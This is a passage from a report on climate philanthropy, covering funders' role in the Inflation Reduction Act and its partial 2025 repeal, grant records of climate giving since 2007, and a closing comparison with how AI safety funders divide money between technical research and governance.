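| Youth mobilisation | Sunrise Movement's charitable arm | Open Society, Packard, Rockefeller Family Fund, Wallace Global Fund and others | More than $1 million each from Open Society and Packard |
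| Advertising | League of Conservation Voters and Climate Power | Only partly disclosed | $50 million by December 2021 |
| Advertising | Environmental Defense Fund and its lobbying arm | Not itemised | $4.4 million by September 2021 |

The National Academies committee published its plan for decarbonising the United States in early 2021 and gave dozens of briefings in Congress. Many of its recommendations ended up in the Inflation Reduction Act or two other laws that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022. Kelly Sims Gallagher, a committee member, also ran a policy lab at Tufts University that had Sloan Foundation money to study green banks and federal loan guarantees. Both policies appeared in the Inflation Reduction Act, but she told Inside Philanthropy that she had "no idea" whether her lab's briefs had influenced it.

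Modellers at Princeton University, the consultancy Rhodium Group and the think tank Energy Innovation estimated how successive drafts of the bill would affect emissions. Advocates used these estimates to help judge which concessions they could accept. For example, the final bill expanded oil and gas leasing, but the modellers estimated that its other provisions would cut emissions by much more than the leasing would add. Many environmental justice groups still objected to the leasing.

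The BlueGreen Alliance brought together unions and environmental groups, which had failed to agree on the 2009 bill. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Climate, jobs, and growth* (2023) describes the alliance's "no surprises" rule, under which members warned each other before publicly taking a position the others opposed. The alliance's members agreed that companies should get larger tax credits if they paid good wages, trained apprentices or built in places that had lost fossil fuel jobs, and Congress adopted this idea.

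Sunrise became famous in November 2018 for a sit-in at the office of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House. The protest drew attention to the Green New Deal, a proposal for huge public investment in clean energy and jobs. Sunrise later joined the Green New Deal Network, which linked climate activists with unions and racial justice groups.

The advertising is the easiest work to count, but it's hard to connect to the result. The League of Conservation Voters announced the $50 million total along with new advertisements in Arizona, Georgia, Nevada and New Hampshire (LCV 2021). All four states had a Democratic senator up for re-election in 2022. Supporting these senators may have kept them loyal or helped them win, but none of them was the main obstacle to the bill. The Environmental Defense Fund targeted the holdouts with a $1 million campaign in West Virginia and Arizona (EDF 2021).

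Climate Power's donors are only partly known. Grantable's *Climate Power*, compiled from tax filings, lists $22.4 million from Fund for a Better Future in 2023 and 2024, after the law passed. Fox News reported that this fund had received most of its money in recent years from two nonprofits overseen by the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss.

Bill Gates lobbied in person, hosting Manchin and other senators at a dinner in Washington in 2019. He had lunch with Manchin and his wife in January 2022 and kept calling Manchin that year. At the lunch, he suggested that workers from closed coal plants could build small nuclear reactors, including those of TerraPower, a company he had founded. Gates said he didn't want to take credit for the law.

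### The votes the law depended on

The law depended first on the 2020 elections. Joe Biden won the presidency, and Democrats won both of Georgia's Senate seats in runoffs on 5 January 2021. No Republican voted for the law, and Republicans would have controlled the Senate if Democrats had lost either seat. Jon Ossoff won the closer race by about 55,000 votes.

Charities can't support candidates, but they can register voters and encourage turnout without taking sides. Sunrise, which also had a political arm, sent organisers to Georgia for the two Senate runoffs. Climate donors could therefore have helped to decide the most important vote, but a climate group that brought out a few thousand more voters would not have changed the result by itself. The parties and their allies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the runoffs.

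Activists have a better claim to have changed what Democrats did with their majority. The party could pass only one or two large bills through reconciliation and could have left climate out. Goodrich (2022) argues in *We Can Thank Green New Dealers for the Inflation Reduction Act* that the movement made clean energy investment something Democrats had to pass. This is plausible, because a task force of Biden's and Bernie Sanders's supporters negotiated Biden's 2020 platform, which borrowed from the Green New Deal. But Biden might have proposed a smaller clean energy programme anyway, as Barack Obama did in 2009.

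The first version of the law, Build Back Better, included up to $555 billion for climate in a package of about $2.2 trillion. It failed when Manchin rejected it on 19 December 2021, citing debt, inflation and other concerns. Months earlier, he had signed a private document with the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, setting out his conditions, which included a smaller bill. Advocates were campaigning for the large bill at the time, and might have pressed for a compromise sooner if they had known about the document. More advertising for the large bill was unlikely to change Manchin's mind.

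Talks collapsed again on 14 July 2022, just after the government reported inflation of 9.1%. Before Manchin and Schumer announced a deal on 27 July, several people and groups tried to answer Manchin's objections. The National Wildlife Federation, which foundations help fund, recruited economists to reassure him about inflation. Senator Chris Coons brought in Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary. Two West Virginia labour groups pointed out that the bill could fund benefits for miners with black lung disease. Gates phoned Schumer to urge patience.

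The economists probably mattered more than the general campaigning at this stage, since they addressed Manchin's stated reason for refusing. But the best-known of them reached him through a senator, and Manchin might have returned to the talks anyway. Most of the account comes from people who had lobbied for the deal, and Manchin's office didn't comment. Inside Philanthropy finds it hard to believe the constant protests against him had no effect. The protests may have kept pressure on him, or made a deal harder for the people trying to win his trust.

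Funders have been more confident that philanthropy influenced the law. In *Philanthropy helped shape the Inflation Reduction Act*, published by ClimateWorks, Reifsteck (2023) says the law included nearly everything that partners in ClimateWorks' electric vehicle campaign had asked for. This shows that the partners and Congress agreed, but it doesn't show how much the campaign influenced the law, because carmakers and unions were also lobbying over the electric vehicle credits.

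### How the campaign differed from 2009

The sponsors of cap and trade needed 60 Senate votes and had at most 60 Democratic seats, while Democrats in 2022 needed 50 votes and had 50 seats. Under reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority, the sponsors of cap and trade could have lost ten Democrats and still passed their bill. But in April 2009 the Senate voted 67 to 31 against using reconciliation for cap and trade, and more than 20 Democrats voted with the majority. Those Democrats didn't want to make it easier to pass a carbon price, whereas every Democrat eventually voted for subsidies in 2022.

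This supports the Breakthrough Institute's old argument that public investment is easier to pass than a carbon price. Skocpol's case for early organising also looks stronger, since the unions and activists had spent years building their alliances. Funders had changed both the policy and the coalition, so comparing the two campaigns can't show which change mattered more.

### What the law was expected to do, and what survived

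When the law passed, modellers expected American emissions to fall to about 40% below their 2005 level by 2030, short of the 50–52% cut the country had promised under the Paris Agreement. Only part of the expected 40% cut was due to the law, because emissions had already fallen by about 17% by 2022 and would have kept falling as clean power got cheaper.

Donald Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act, on 4 July 2025. Like the earlier law, it passed through reconciliation, and Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. It ended the credits for electric car buyers. Wind and solar projects lost theirs unless developers began construction by July 2026 or could finish by the end of 2027. Credits for storage, nuclear power, geothermal power and carbon capture survived, most of them with new restrictions, as did many manufacturing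 credits. Congress also cancelled most of the grant and loan programmes.

The Trump administration went further on its own, freezing permits, ordering work on some projects to stop, withholding money the government had already committed and moving to repeal climate regulations. The table uses the Roosevelt Institute's figures to show how three groups of modellers revised their projections.

| Modeller | Cut from 2005 to 2035 under Biden-era policy | Cut from 2005 to 2035 after the 2025 law |
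|---|---|---|
| Princeton University | 40–44% | 25% |
| Rhodium Group | 41% | 32% |
| Energy Innovation | 45% | 41% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different policies. Princeton's lower figure also assumes the repeal of regulations on power plants and cars. C2ES's *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025) cites an emissions increase of 470 million tons by 2035 from the 2025 law alone, about 7% of the country's 2005 emissions.

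The most optimistic reading is about electricity. In *Glass Half Full*, Bermel (2026) calculates that 74% of the new clean power capacity and 67% of the power-sector emissions cuts that Biden's policies would have delivered between 2025 and 2035 will survive the changes. Onshore wind accounts for most of the lost capacity. Bermel used Energy Innovation's model, which shows the smallest effect of the three models and doesn't fully capture the permit freezes and other executive actions.

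The 67% is also easy to misread because Bermel counts all cuts since 2021, including those that would have happened without any climate law. Suppose power-sector emissions would have fallen by 900 million tonnes under Biden's policies, by 600 million after the repeal, and by 500 million if Congress had never passed the 2022 law. Two-thirds of the total cut would then survive the repeal, but only a quarter of the 400 million tonnes that Biden's policies added.

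Donors who favour innovation have a different reason to think the important part survived. Ackva of Founders Pledge argued after the law passed that the policies cutting American emissions fastest were probably the least important globally, because they supported technology that was already spreading. On this view, losing the solar credit matters less than keeping the geothermal one. But the argument depends on the newer technologies succeeding, and Bermel's model projects almost no new nuclear or geothermal power by 2035 under either set of policies. The model may be too pessimistic, but if it is right, the surviving credits for those technologies will have achieved little by then.

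### Did factories in Republican districts protect the law?

Many supporters expected the law to become hard to repeal once it created jobs in Republican areas. In Olano's *A behind-the-scenes look at how the Inflation Reduction Act came together*, Danielle Deiseroth of the polling group Data for Progress compared it to Obama's health care law. In August 2024, the Hewlett Foundation assumed in its five-year goals that the main provisions would last for the rest of the decade. The foundation thought it plausible that even "a hard turn toward authoritarian populism" would not force a repeal.

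To help put the law into practice, thirty-three grantmakers provided more than $230 million to support communities and nonprofits with 1,979 projects, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *On Second Anniversary of Climate Bill, Funders Top Goals to Help Nonprofits* (2024). They did this partly to build support for the law by making its benefits visible.

About two dozen Republicans in Congress said they wanted to keep clean energy incentives, but almost all of them voted for the 2025 law (Bittle 2026, *Biden's climate law is dead. The energy transition might not be*). The bill also contained Trump's tax cuts, so a member who wanted to save a battery factory's subsidy had to vote against the president's main priority. The credits had also become expensive, so repealing them would help pay for the tax cuts.

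Local investment may still have limited the repeal. Early proposals would have eliminated all the credits, but the final law kept many of those for factories. The Senate also dropped a proposed tax on new wind and solar projects. But wind and solar lost their credits despite large investments in Republican states such as Texas and Iowa, while nuclear and geothermal power, which Republicans already liked, kept theirs. Local jobs seem to have helped protect the credits most when the technology was also politically acceptable.

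Direct spending on the law's defence is harder to trace. Kindora's *The Heising-Simons Foundation* lists $100,000 in 2025 for defending the tax credits, part of a $900,000 grant to the Advanced Energy Institute. Kindora's *Breakthrough Energy Action Inc* lists $10.5 million that year from Gates's lobbying arm to the League of Conservation Voters for "policy implementation", but doesn't show whether the grant came before or after the group dismissed its policy staff in March. Some donors also supported conservative groups that made the economic case for the credits to Republicans. Founders Pledge paid for the separate campaign to save the Loan Programs Office.

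In November 2020, Crystal Hayling of the Libra Foundation, which funds grassroots groups, warned that "switches in power can erode those successes overnight". She wanted donors to build political support among voters, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With Federal Climate Action Back on the Table, How Will Funders Respond?* But in 2024 voters elected a president who had promised to undo the Inflation Reduction Act, and work in a few thousand communities was unlikely to outweigh that within two years.

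### What a law is worth if it lasts three years or ten

An estimate of what advocacy achieved should include how long the policy is likely to last. Suppose, for illustration, that donors spend $200 million on a campaign and deserve 5% of the credit for a law. Suppose also that each year the law is in force, it leads companies to build plants that avoid 50 million tonnes of emissions a year for 20 years, or 1 billion tonnes in total. After ten years, the plants would be avoiding 500 million tonnes a year, close to the effect that C2ES cites.

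New subsidies usually start slowly, because developers need time to find sites and get permits. The second row assumes the law produces 20% of its usual construction in the first year, 60% in the second and 100% from the third year on. The last row is for a rule that makes existing coal plants run less, cutting emissions by another 50 million tonnes in each year it is in force. When the rule ends, owners go back to running the plants as before.

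| Policy | Total cut if it lasts 3 years (billion tonnes) | Total cut if it lasts 10 years (billion tonnes) | Donors' cost per tonne, 3 years | Donors' cost per tonne, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for new plants | 3.0 | 10.0 | $1.33 | $0.40 |
| The same subsidy with a slow start | 1.8 | 8.8 | $2.22 | $0.45 |
| Rule for existing plants | 0.3 | 2.75 | $13.33 | $1.45 |

Early repeal raises donors' cost per tonne about fivefold for the slow-starting subsidy and about ninefold for the rule. The subsidy's cost rises less because solar farms keep running after their tax credit ends. Its cost per tonne may be lower still if the extra construction makes later plants cheaper. The table leaves out that effect and the cost to taxpayers.

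The same numbers can be used to estimate the value of defending a law. With a slow start, a subsidy that lasts ten years avoids 7 billion more tonnes of emissions than one that lasts three. A $50 million campaign that raises the chance of the subsidy lasting ten years by one percentage point would therefore avoid an expected 70 million tonnes, at about $0.71 per tonne, which is close to the original campaign's cost per tonne.

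### Clean power in late 2026

The repeal has reduced clean energy investment but hasn't stopped the country's clean energy boom. Companies cancelled $57 billion of planned projects in 2025, equal to 41% of what they announced that year, compared with 5% in 2023. Developers are still adding record amounts of clean power, according to *Renewables boom faces a Trump-era cliff* (Harder, 2026). Some are using credits they secured before the deadlines, and data centres need all the electricity they can get. Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use* reported in November that power plants were on track to emit less carbon dioxide in 2026 than in 2025, despite record demand.

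The industry's main trade group warns that growth could drop sharply as soon as 2028, after the credits expire for most new wind and solar projects. Solar companies have turned to influencing elections. Most of the Republican lawmakers a solar political action committee targeted in November 2026 lost their seats, according to Canary Media's *Solar PAC got revenge on clean energy’s enemies in Congress*. The committee is now preparing for the 2028 elections. Trump can veto any bill to restore the credits until he leaves office in January 2029.

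## What grant records show about the division of money, 2007–2024

Many donors never published what they spent on the campaign for the Inflation Reduction Act, so nobody can add up the campaign's full cost. Foundation grants are easier to trace because American foundations list them on public tax returns, and many also keep searchable databases. Since 2007, researchers have used these records, along with surveys, to estimate how climate funders divide their money.

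### Five counts of climate giving

*Design to Win* based its figure of $210 million a year on what 28 foundations, most of them American, said they were spending. California Environmental Associates called the figure conservative because it left out some relevant work, such as preventing deforestation. The consultants didn't name the foundations, so nobody can check the total against grant records. The $210 million was about a fifteenth of the $3.2 billion that American donors gave to health in 2004.

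For *Climate Shift* (2011), Matthew Nisbet and four graduate students sorted 1,248 individual grants, totaling $368 million, from nine foundations that had aligned themselves with *Design to Win*. He listed grants to ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation separately to avoid counting the same money twice, once when a foundation such as Hewlett gave it to a regrantor and again when the regrantor passed it on. Nisbet's later article dates the $368 million to 2008–2011, or $92 million a year, but the original data cover only 2008–2010, which makes the average about $123 million a year. Several foundations' records were missing for part of that period, and filling the gaps with their previous year's giving raises the average to about $187 million.

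Nisbet's second count, of 2,502 grants by 19 foundations, covers only work in the United States from 2011 to 2015. He assigned each grant one main purpose, so the shares add up to 100%, whereas in the first count a grant could fall into several categories. The second count is also incomplete, because it leaves out the Sea Change Foundation and has only two years of grants from ClimateWorks and from Bloomberg's foundation. The Bloomberg gap is large, since the count includes $24 million from the foundation, while Bloomberg gave an estimated $164 million to campaigns against American coal plants between 2011 and 2017.

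ClimateWorks has tracked climate giving worldwide since 2020. Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues (2024), in *Funding trends 2024*, combined data from more than 90 climate foundations with tax returns and other public records. They count money when a foundation pays it, so a $50 million gift spread over ten years adds $5 million a year. If they don't know how long a grant lasts, they count all of it in the first year. By this method, foundation giving rose from $1.7 billion in 2019 to $4.8 billion in 2023. The next edition's figure for 2024 is $6 billion, according to Menon and Dooley.

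| Count | Period | What it covers | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Environmental Associates | 2007 | Spending reported by 28 foundations | $210 million | $210 million |
| *Climate Shift* | 2008–2010 | Grants by nine aligned foundations | $368 million | $123 million |
| Nisbet | 2011–2015 | US grants by 19 foundations | $557 million | $111 million |
| Esmaeili and colleagues | 2019–2023 | Foundation giving worldwide | $16.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
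| Menon and Dooley | 2024 | Foundation giving worldwide | $6 billion | $6 billion |

Climate giving grew quickly, but most of the jump in the last column after 2015 comes from adding other countries and many more foundations, so the column should not be read as a trend. Estimates for a single year also depend on the definitions used. McKinsey's *It’s time for philanthropy to step up the fight against climate change* counts about $320 million of climate grants from American grantmakers in 2020, or 0.5% of everything they gave. ClimateWorks counts $2.3 billion that year from foundations worldwide. Foreign foundations probably explain only part of that difference.

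ClimateWorks also revises its figures each year. It first estimated that foundation giving grew 12% in 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Flatlined in 2022, but Foundation Giving Rose Slightly* (2023). A year later, its figures implied growth of 24%. Menon and Dooley call the $6 billion for 2024 a 30% increase, which implies about $4.6 billion for 2023 instead of the $4.8 billion published earlier. A single year's reported change is therefore not very reliable. ClimateWorks also depends on some of the foundations it tracks, including the Bezos Earth Fund and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, according to Devex's *Climate philanthropy report shows 'disappointing' lack of funding*.

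Individual donors are the biggest gap in the grant records. Esmaeili and colleagues estimate that individuals gave $5–11 billion to climate mitigation in 2023, more than foundations did, but the estimate comes from market research and has no breakdown by purpose. The foundation counts also omit the more than $40 million that the hedge fund manager Julian Robertson gave the Environmental Defense Fund from 2005 to 2009, which was 28% of what the group spent on climate change.

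### What American foundations paid for after cap and trade

Nisbet's second count has the clearest categories.

| Main purpose of US grants, 2011–2015 | $ million | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilisation | 151.5 | 27.2 |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | 140.3 | 25.2 |
| Other climate policy, adaptation and related research | 91.4 | 16.4 |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | 72.6 | 13.0 |
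| Limiting fossil fuels | 69.4 | 12.5 |
| Cleaner transport | 21.0 | 3.8 |
| Natural gas, carbon capture and innovation policy | 10.5 | 1.9 |

Very little money went to innovation advocacy. Grants to promote research spending or the government's role in innovation came to $673,000, about 0.12% of the total. In 2008–2010, grants that mentioned the government's role in innovation had come to $1.2 million, about 0.3% of that period's total.

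The foundations also dropped carbon pricing almost completely. In 2008–2010, grants that included work on cap and trade totaled $39 million, more than a tenth of all the money given. In the next five years, the larger group of foundations gave $740,000 to promote carbon taxes or permit trading. They put more into power plant regulation and work in cities and states, areas where they could still make progress without Congress.

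Nisbet told the journalist Marc Gunther that climate funders had a "very strong, long-standing technology bias" towards renewables and efficiency (Gunther 2018, *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change*). The table supports him, but his choice of 19 foundations may make the bias look stronger than it was. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* names two funders outside the sample that backed groups promoting nuclear power, the Pritzker Innovation Fund and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Cummings had given millions to the Breakthrough Institute and also helped pay for Nisbet's study.

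Grant descriptions can also leave out what the money was used for. Nisbet found almost no funding specifically for carbon capture or nuclear power, but the same foundations gave $8.5 million to the Clean Air Task Force, which works on both. The group also works on other kinds of pollution, so the share spent on carbon capture and nuclear power could be small.

### The worldwide shares, 2019–2023

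Esmaeili and colleagues publish average yearly giving for each purpose and region. The table shows totals across regions. Its rows add up to about $3.5 billion a year, or $17.5 billion over five years, but their report gives a total of $16.4 billion, so the shares are approximate.

| Category | Average per year ($ million) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Other strategies, including innovation, health and justice | 415 | 12 |
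| Clean electricity | 385 | 11 |
| General support and capacity-building | 384 | 11 |
| Public engagement | 382 | 11 |
| Transport, buildings and industry | 333 | 10 |
| Governance, diplomacy and legal work | 295 | 8 |
| Forests | 286 | 8 |
| Food and agriculture | 250 | 7 |
| Sustainable finance | 223 | 6 |
| Opposing fossil fuel supply and coal power | 188 | 5 |
| Cities, methane and other fast-acting pollutants | 181 | 5 |
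| Carbon removal | 172 | 5 |

Dividing by $16.4 billion instead would raise the share for governance and legal work to 9% and the share for public engagement to 12%, and leave carbon removal at 5%. That 5% overstates funding for new technology, because ClimateWorks counts planting trees and storing carbon in farm soil as carbon removal.

The mix of funding varies a lot by country. Public engagement and governance work make up 29% of the money for the United States but only 7% for India, where clean electricity alone gets 37%. An American donor who looks only at domestic grants will therefore overestimate how much of the field's work is political.

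Clean electricity was still the largest sector in 2024, at $840 million, more than twice its average for the previous five years. Some of that increase may come from relabelling, since ClimateWorks changed how it categorized funding in the 2026 edition. Menon and Dooley also report that more than 70% of funding directed to a single country or region still went to the United States and Europe.

### Why the categories don't separate technology from policy

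ClimateWorks sorts grants mainly by economic sector, so its categories do not separate technology development from policy advocacy. Clean electricity covers both building renewable power and reforming how utilities work, so it would include a grant for solar panels on a clinic and a grant for lawyers who argue before a utility commission. General support for a group that lobbies for electric cars counts as transport. ClimateWorks puts innovation under "other strategies", along with air quality, health and lifestyle change.

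Governance and legal work, public engagement and opposition to fossil fuels are mostly policy advocacy as defined here, and together they received about 25% of the money. The other 75% could have paid for either policy advocacy or technology development, so policy advocacy's share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of the total.

Nisbet's narrower categories suggest that it was near the top of that range, at least in the United States. The lines in his data most likely to include hardware or laboratory work are renewable power and retrofits for affordable housing ($25.2 million), research on renewables and efficiency ($8.8 million), and a single $168,000 grant for an innovation prize. Together they make up about 6% of the total, and some of that surely went to studies and campaigning. A few grants in other categories may have paid for equipment. But these foundations mostly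 paid people to influence governments, companies and voters, and disagreed about what to ask for. There is little sign that they were ever split evenly between building technology and changing policy.

### Adding the investors

Donors who wanted to develop technology often invested instead of making grants, and counts of grants leave those investments out. Breakthrough Energy Ventures, the largest philanthropic example, raised more than $3.5 billion for its three funds. If it spread that evenly over the ten years from 2016, it invested about $1.75 billion between 2019 and 2023. Catalyst, Breakthrough Energy's programme for first-of-a-kind plants, might add $400 million over the same period, assuming it spent $800 million evenly from 2022 to 2025.

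Together these come to $2.15 billion, about 12% of the combined $18.6 billion. By this rough estimate, one billionaire's organisation put more money into technology companies and plants than all foundations put into governance, diplomacy and legal work worldwide.

But investors, unlike donors, hope to get their money back. If Breakthrough Energy's backers eventually recover 80 cents of each dollar, they will have given away only $430 million, and the share falls to under 3%. If the funds make a profit, the backers will have given away nothing, although they still took a risk that other investors might have refused. Counting all venture capital for energy start-ups would add far more money than the grants themselves. Most of it comes from ordinary investors, so it is weak evidence of donors' choices, but it does affect how much a donor's extra dollar is worth to a start-up.

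Large personal gifts can also affect these figures. In 2022, the family of the venture capitalist John Doerr announced $1 billion for a climate and sustainability school at Stanford University. Paid all at once, the gift would have equalled 6% of five years of foundation giving.

### How few funders decide

In Nisbet's 2011–2015 data, the Energy Foundation and the Hewlett, Kresge and MacArthur foundations gave 52% of the money. The Sierra Club received 9%, and the 20 largest grantees received $230 million of the $557 million total. Nisbet describes that as more than half, but it is 41%. *Climate Shift* also overstates the share for 2008–2010, when the top 25 grantees received 49% of the money. The grants were still highly concentrated in both periods.

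Funding was more concentrated than the names on the grants suggest. Packard made only $23 million of American grants directly, which puts it tenth of the 19. But it also gave ClimateWorks $299 million, nearly 70% of what seven foundations gave ClimateWorks to redistribute around the world. ClimateWorks supplied about half of the block grants that the Energy Foundation received. If ClimateWorks drew on its donors' money in proportion to what each gave, about a third of the Energy Foundation's block grants came from Packard.

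In the ten years to early 2018, ClimateWorks took in $1.3 billion and the Energy Foundation $940 million. Gunther estimated in *The failure of climate philanthropy* (2018) that donors were then spending between $600 million and $1.2 billion a year on climate change. The two regrantors' combined average annual income equaled 19–37% of that estimate, though this double-counts the money that passed through both.

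The field has since outgrown them. ClimateWorks received $335 million in 2024 and gave away $230 million, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). Its income equaled less than 6% of that year's foundation giving. Newer funders operate on the same scale. Laurene Powell Jobs set up the Waverly Street Foundation in 2021 to spend $3.5 billion by 2035, or about $250 million a year.

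### How one plan spreads

A shared plan can outlast a dominant funder because people and advice move between organisations. The consultant who led the work on *Design to Win* became head of programmes at ClimateWorks, and officials from Packard, Doris Duke, Oak and the Energy Foundation had sat on the report's steering committee. The largest grantee of 2008–2010, the Bipartisan Policy Center, received $34.7 million, nearly all of it from Hewlett and ClimateWorks. Hal Harvey of ClimateWorks was on the centre's board.

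New donors often go to the same people for advice. ClimateWorks created an organisation that gives rich donors free advice on climate giving and made it independent in 2019, according to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*. In 2020 MacKenzie Scott gave $125 million for climate work, and several of the groups she chose belonged to the ClimateWorks network, though it isn't known whether she used the service. Charlotte Pera, who used to run ClimateWorks, later became involved in Jeff Bezos's climate giving. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Climate Change Be Stopped* said she would probably bring some of ClimateWorks' approach with her.

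By 2023, McKinsey, whose analysis had shaped ClimateWorks' first strategy, was again advising climate funders. Its consultants, this time unpaid, interviewed more than a hundred philanthropies, governments and others to draw up a list of projects for GAEA, a new funder group that includes ClimateWorks. The list included retiring coal plants in the Philippines and supporting green steel in India, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Millions to Move Trillions?*.

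Still, funders in this small network didn't always agree, and even one foundation could support conflicting approaches. From 2011 to 2015, Hewlett helped pay for the Environmental Defense Fund's work to make natural gas production cleaner, and it also gave $1.5 million to groups trying to restrict or ban fracking. Smaller funders such as the Park Foundation and the Heinz Endowments backed local campaigns against gas that the original *Design to Win* group had mostly ignored.

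### The case for and against concentration

Pooling money lets funders take on projects that none would run alone. In 2021 more than 20 philanthropies set up the Global Methane Hub with $223 million, and work on methane and similar pollutants then grew faster than any other sector. A pooled fund can also hire local specialists. Menon says foundations often avoid Africa, Asia and Latin America because they can't vet grantees there and because sending money across borders is expensive. A regional regrantor can handle the vetting and transfers once for all of them.

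The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How to Build a Climate Funding Strategy in the Age of Trump* suggests that some nonprofits should merge, with foundations paying for the transition. Merging makes sense for groups that duplicate each other's work, but it is riskier when two groups are testing different strategies, because a merger will usually end one of the tests.

The successes that pooled funds report are also hard to credit to pooling. The Drive Electric Campaign, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, aimed for electric cars to reach an average of 15% of sales in China, the United States, Europe and India. Sales reached that level in 2022, four years early. Governments and carmakers had spent far more on electric cars than the campaign had, and nobody knows whether funders acting separately would have achieved less.

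The strongest argument against concentration is that funders who share a plan also share its mistakes, as they did when they counted on a national carbon price. Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust to Risk* that before Donald Trump's return, the climate community again made a shared mistake by overestimating support for climate policy and investing too little outside the "progressive bubble". Nisbet's data fit the second criticism, since only $2 million of the $557 million (0.4%) went to engaging Republicans and conservatives. Ackva has a stake in this criticism because his own fund has invested heavily in conservative groups, but the grant figures are Nisbet's.

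Concentration also leaves grantees dependent on a few donors. Bloomberg and MacArthur supplied at least $35 million of the $49 million counted for the Sierra Club in 2011–2015. All $20 million counted for Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection came from the Skoll Global Threats Fund. Both groups had other income, but a grantee that relies this heavily on one or two donors will hesitate to tell them that the strategy is wrong.

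A donor can do more damage by leaving than by giving bad advice. If each donor has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, a group with one donor has a 10% chance of losing all its money. A group with ten donors who give equal amounts and decide independently has about a 0.2% chance of losing half its money or more. That protection mostly disappears if the ten share an adviser or react to an election in the same way.

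Such losses are hard to see in the overall total. Menon and Dooley report early signs that climate giving held steady or grew in 2025, even though Breakthrough Energy closed its policy programme that year.

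## How AI safety funders divide their money, and how far the climate comparison holds

Donors who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) face a choice much like the one climate donors have argued about since 1991. They can pay for technical AI safety research, to make AI systems behave as intended and test whether they do, or for AI governance work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that constrain the companies building and using those systems. AI safety philanthropy is younger and smaller than climate philanthropy, and it depends even more on a single donor.

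### Who pays for AI safety work

That donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The table groups the estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects in public.

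| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and adviser, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to rich donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund in Britain and Sweden | Not published | 100 |
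| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fast grants from a pool of donors | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | | 17 | 53 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

By these figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026. In Nisbet's count of American climate grants, four foundations together supplied 52%.

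The shares are rough. Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and leaving that out lowers its 2025 share to 67%. Manifund counts all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million as AI safety money, whereas *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at about 86%. Some money appears in two rows. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it hadn't published a list. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels in its wider grants database, and that some of the fund totals in the database are Manifund's best guesses.

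Even the total donated to AI safety in 2017 is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient, puts it at about $9 million. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which draws on a table of 323 documented events, reports that Coefficient alone gave $43.2 million to technical safety that year, including $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Without the OpenAI grant, Coefficient's giving would still be $13.2 million, more than the guide's total for all donors.

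Governments now pay for AI safety research too. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, and $76 million from Canadian, American and Australian programmes. Its conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful, because the comparison includes only grants that could be listed individually. Those grants total about $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, whereas Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 alone, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

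The biggest omission from all these totals is AI companies' spending on their own safety staff and computing. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a team working on how to control superhuman systems, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. The companies' outside giving is easier to see. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that Britain's AI Security Institute runs with philanthropists. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing time to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and valued the commitment at $250 million over five years. The leading laboratories' trade body set up a $10 million fund in 2023, which now appears to be winding down.

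### How much goes to research and how much to governance

The most direct comparison is for grants made in 2023, of which *A genealogy of AI safety* counts $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance, a split of 57% to 43%. Governance had received only $0.4 million in 2018.

But the split leaves out the largest category, "field-building", which has received $326.1 million of about $764 million in itemised grants since 2005. It covers training programmes, fellowships, regranting funds and some large government schemes. A programme such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, produces both technical researchers and people who go to work in government, so nobody can say in advance whether a fellowship will count as technical or policy funding.

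The balance appears to have since moved towards research. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its wider total for technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million to $351 million, so the technical share went from 27% to 45%. The remainder includes computer security and training, and Coefficient doesn't make clear whether it includes any policy work, so it can't be used to measure governance funding.

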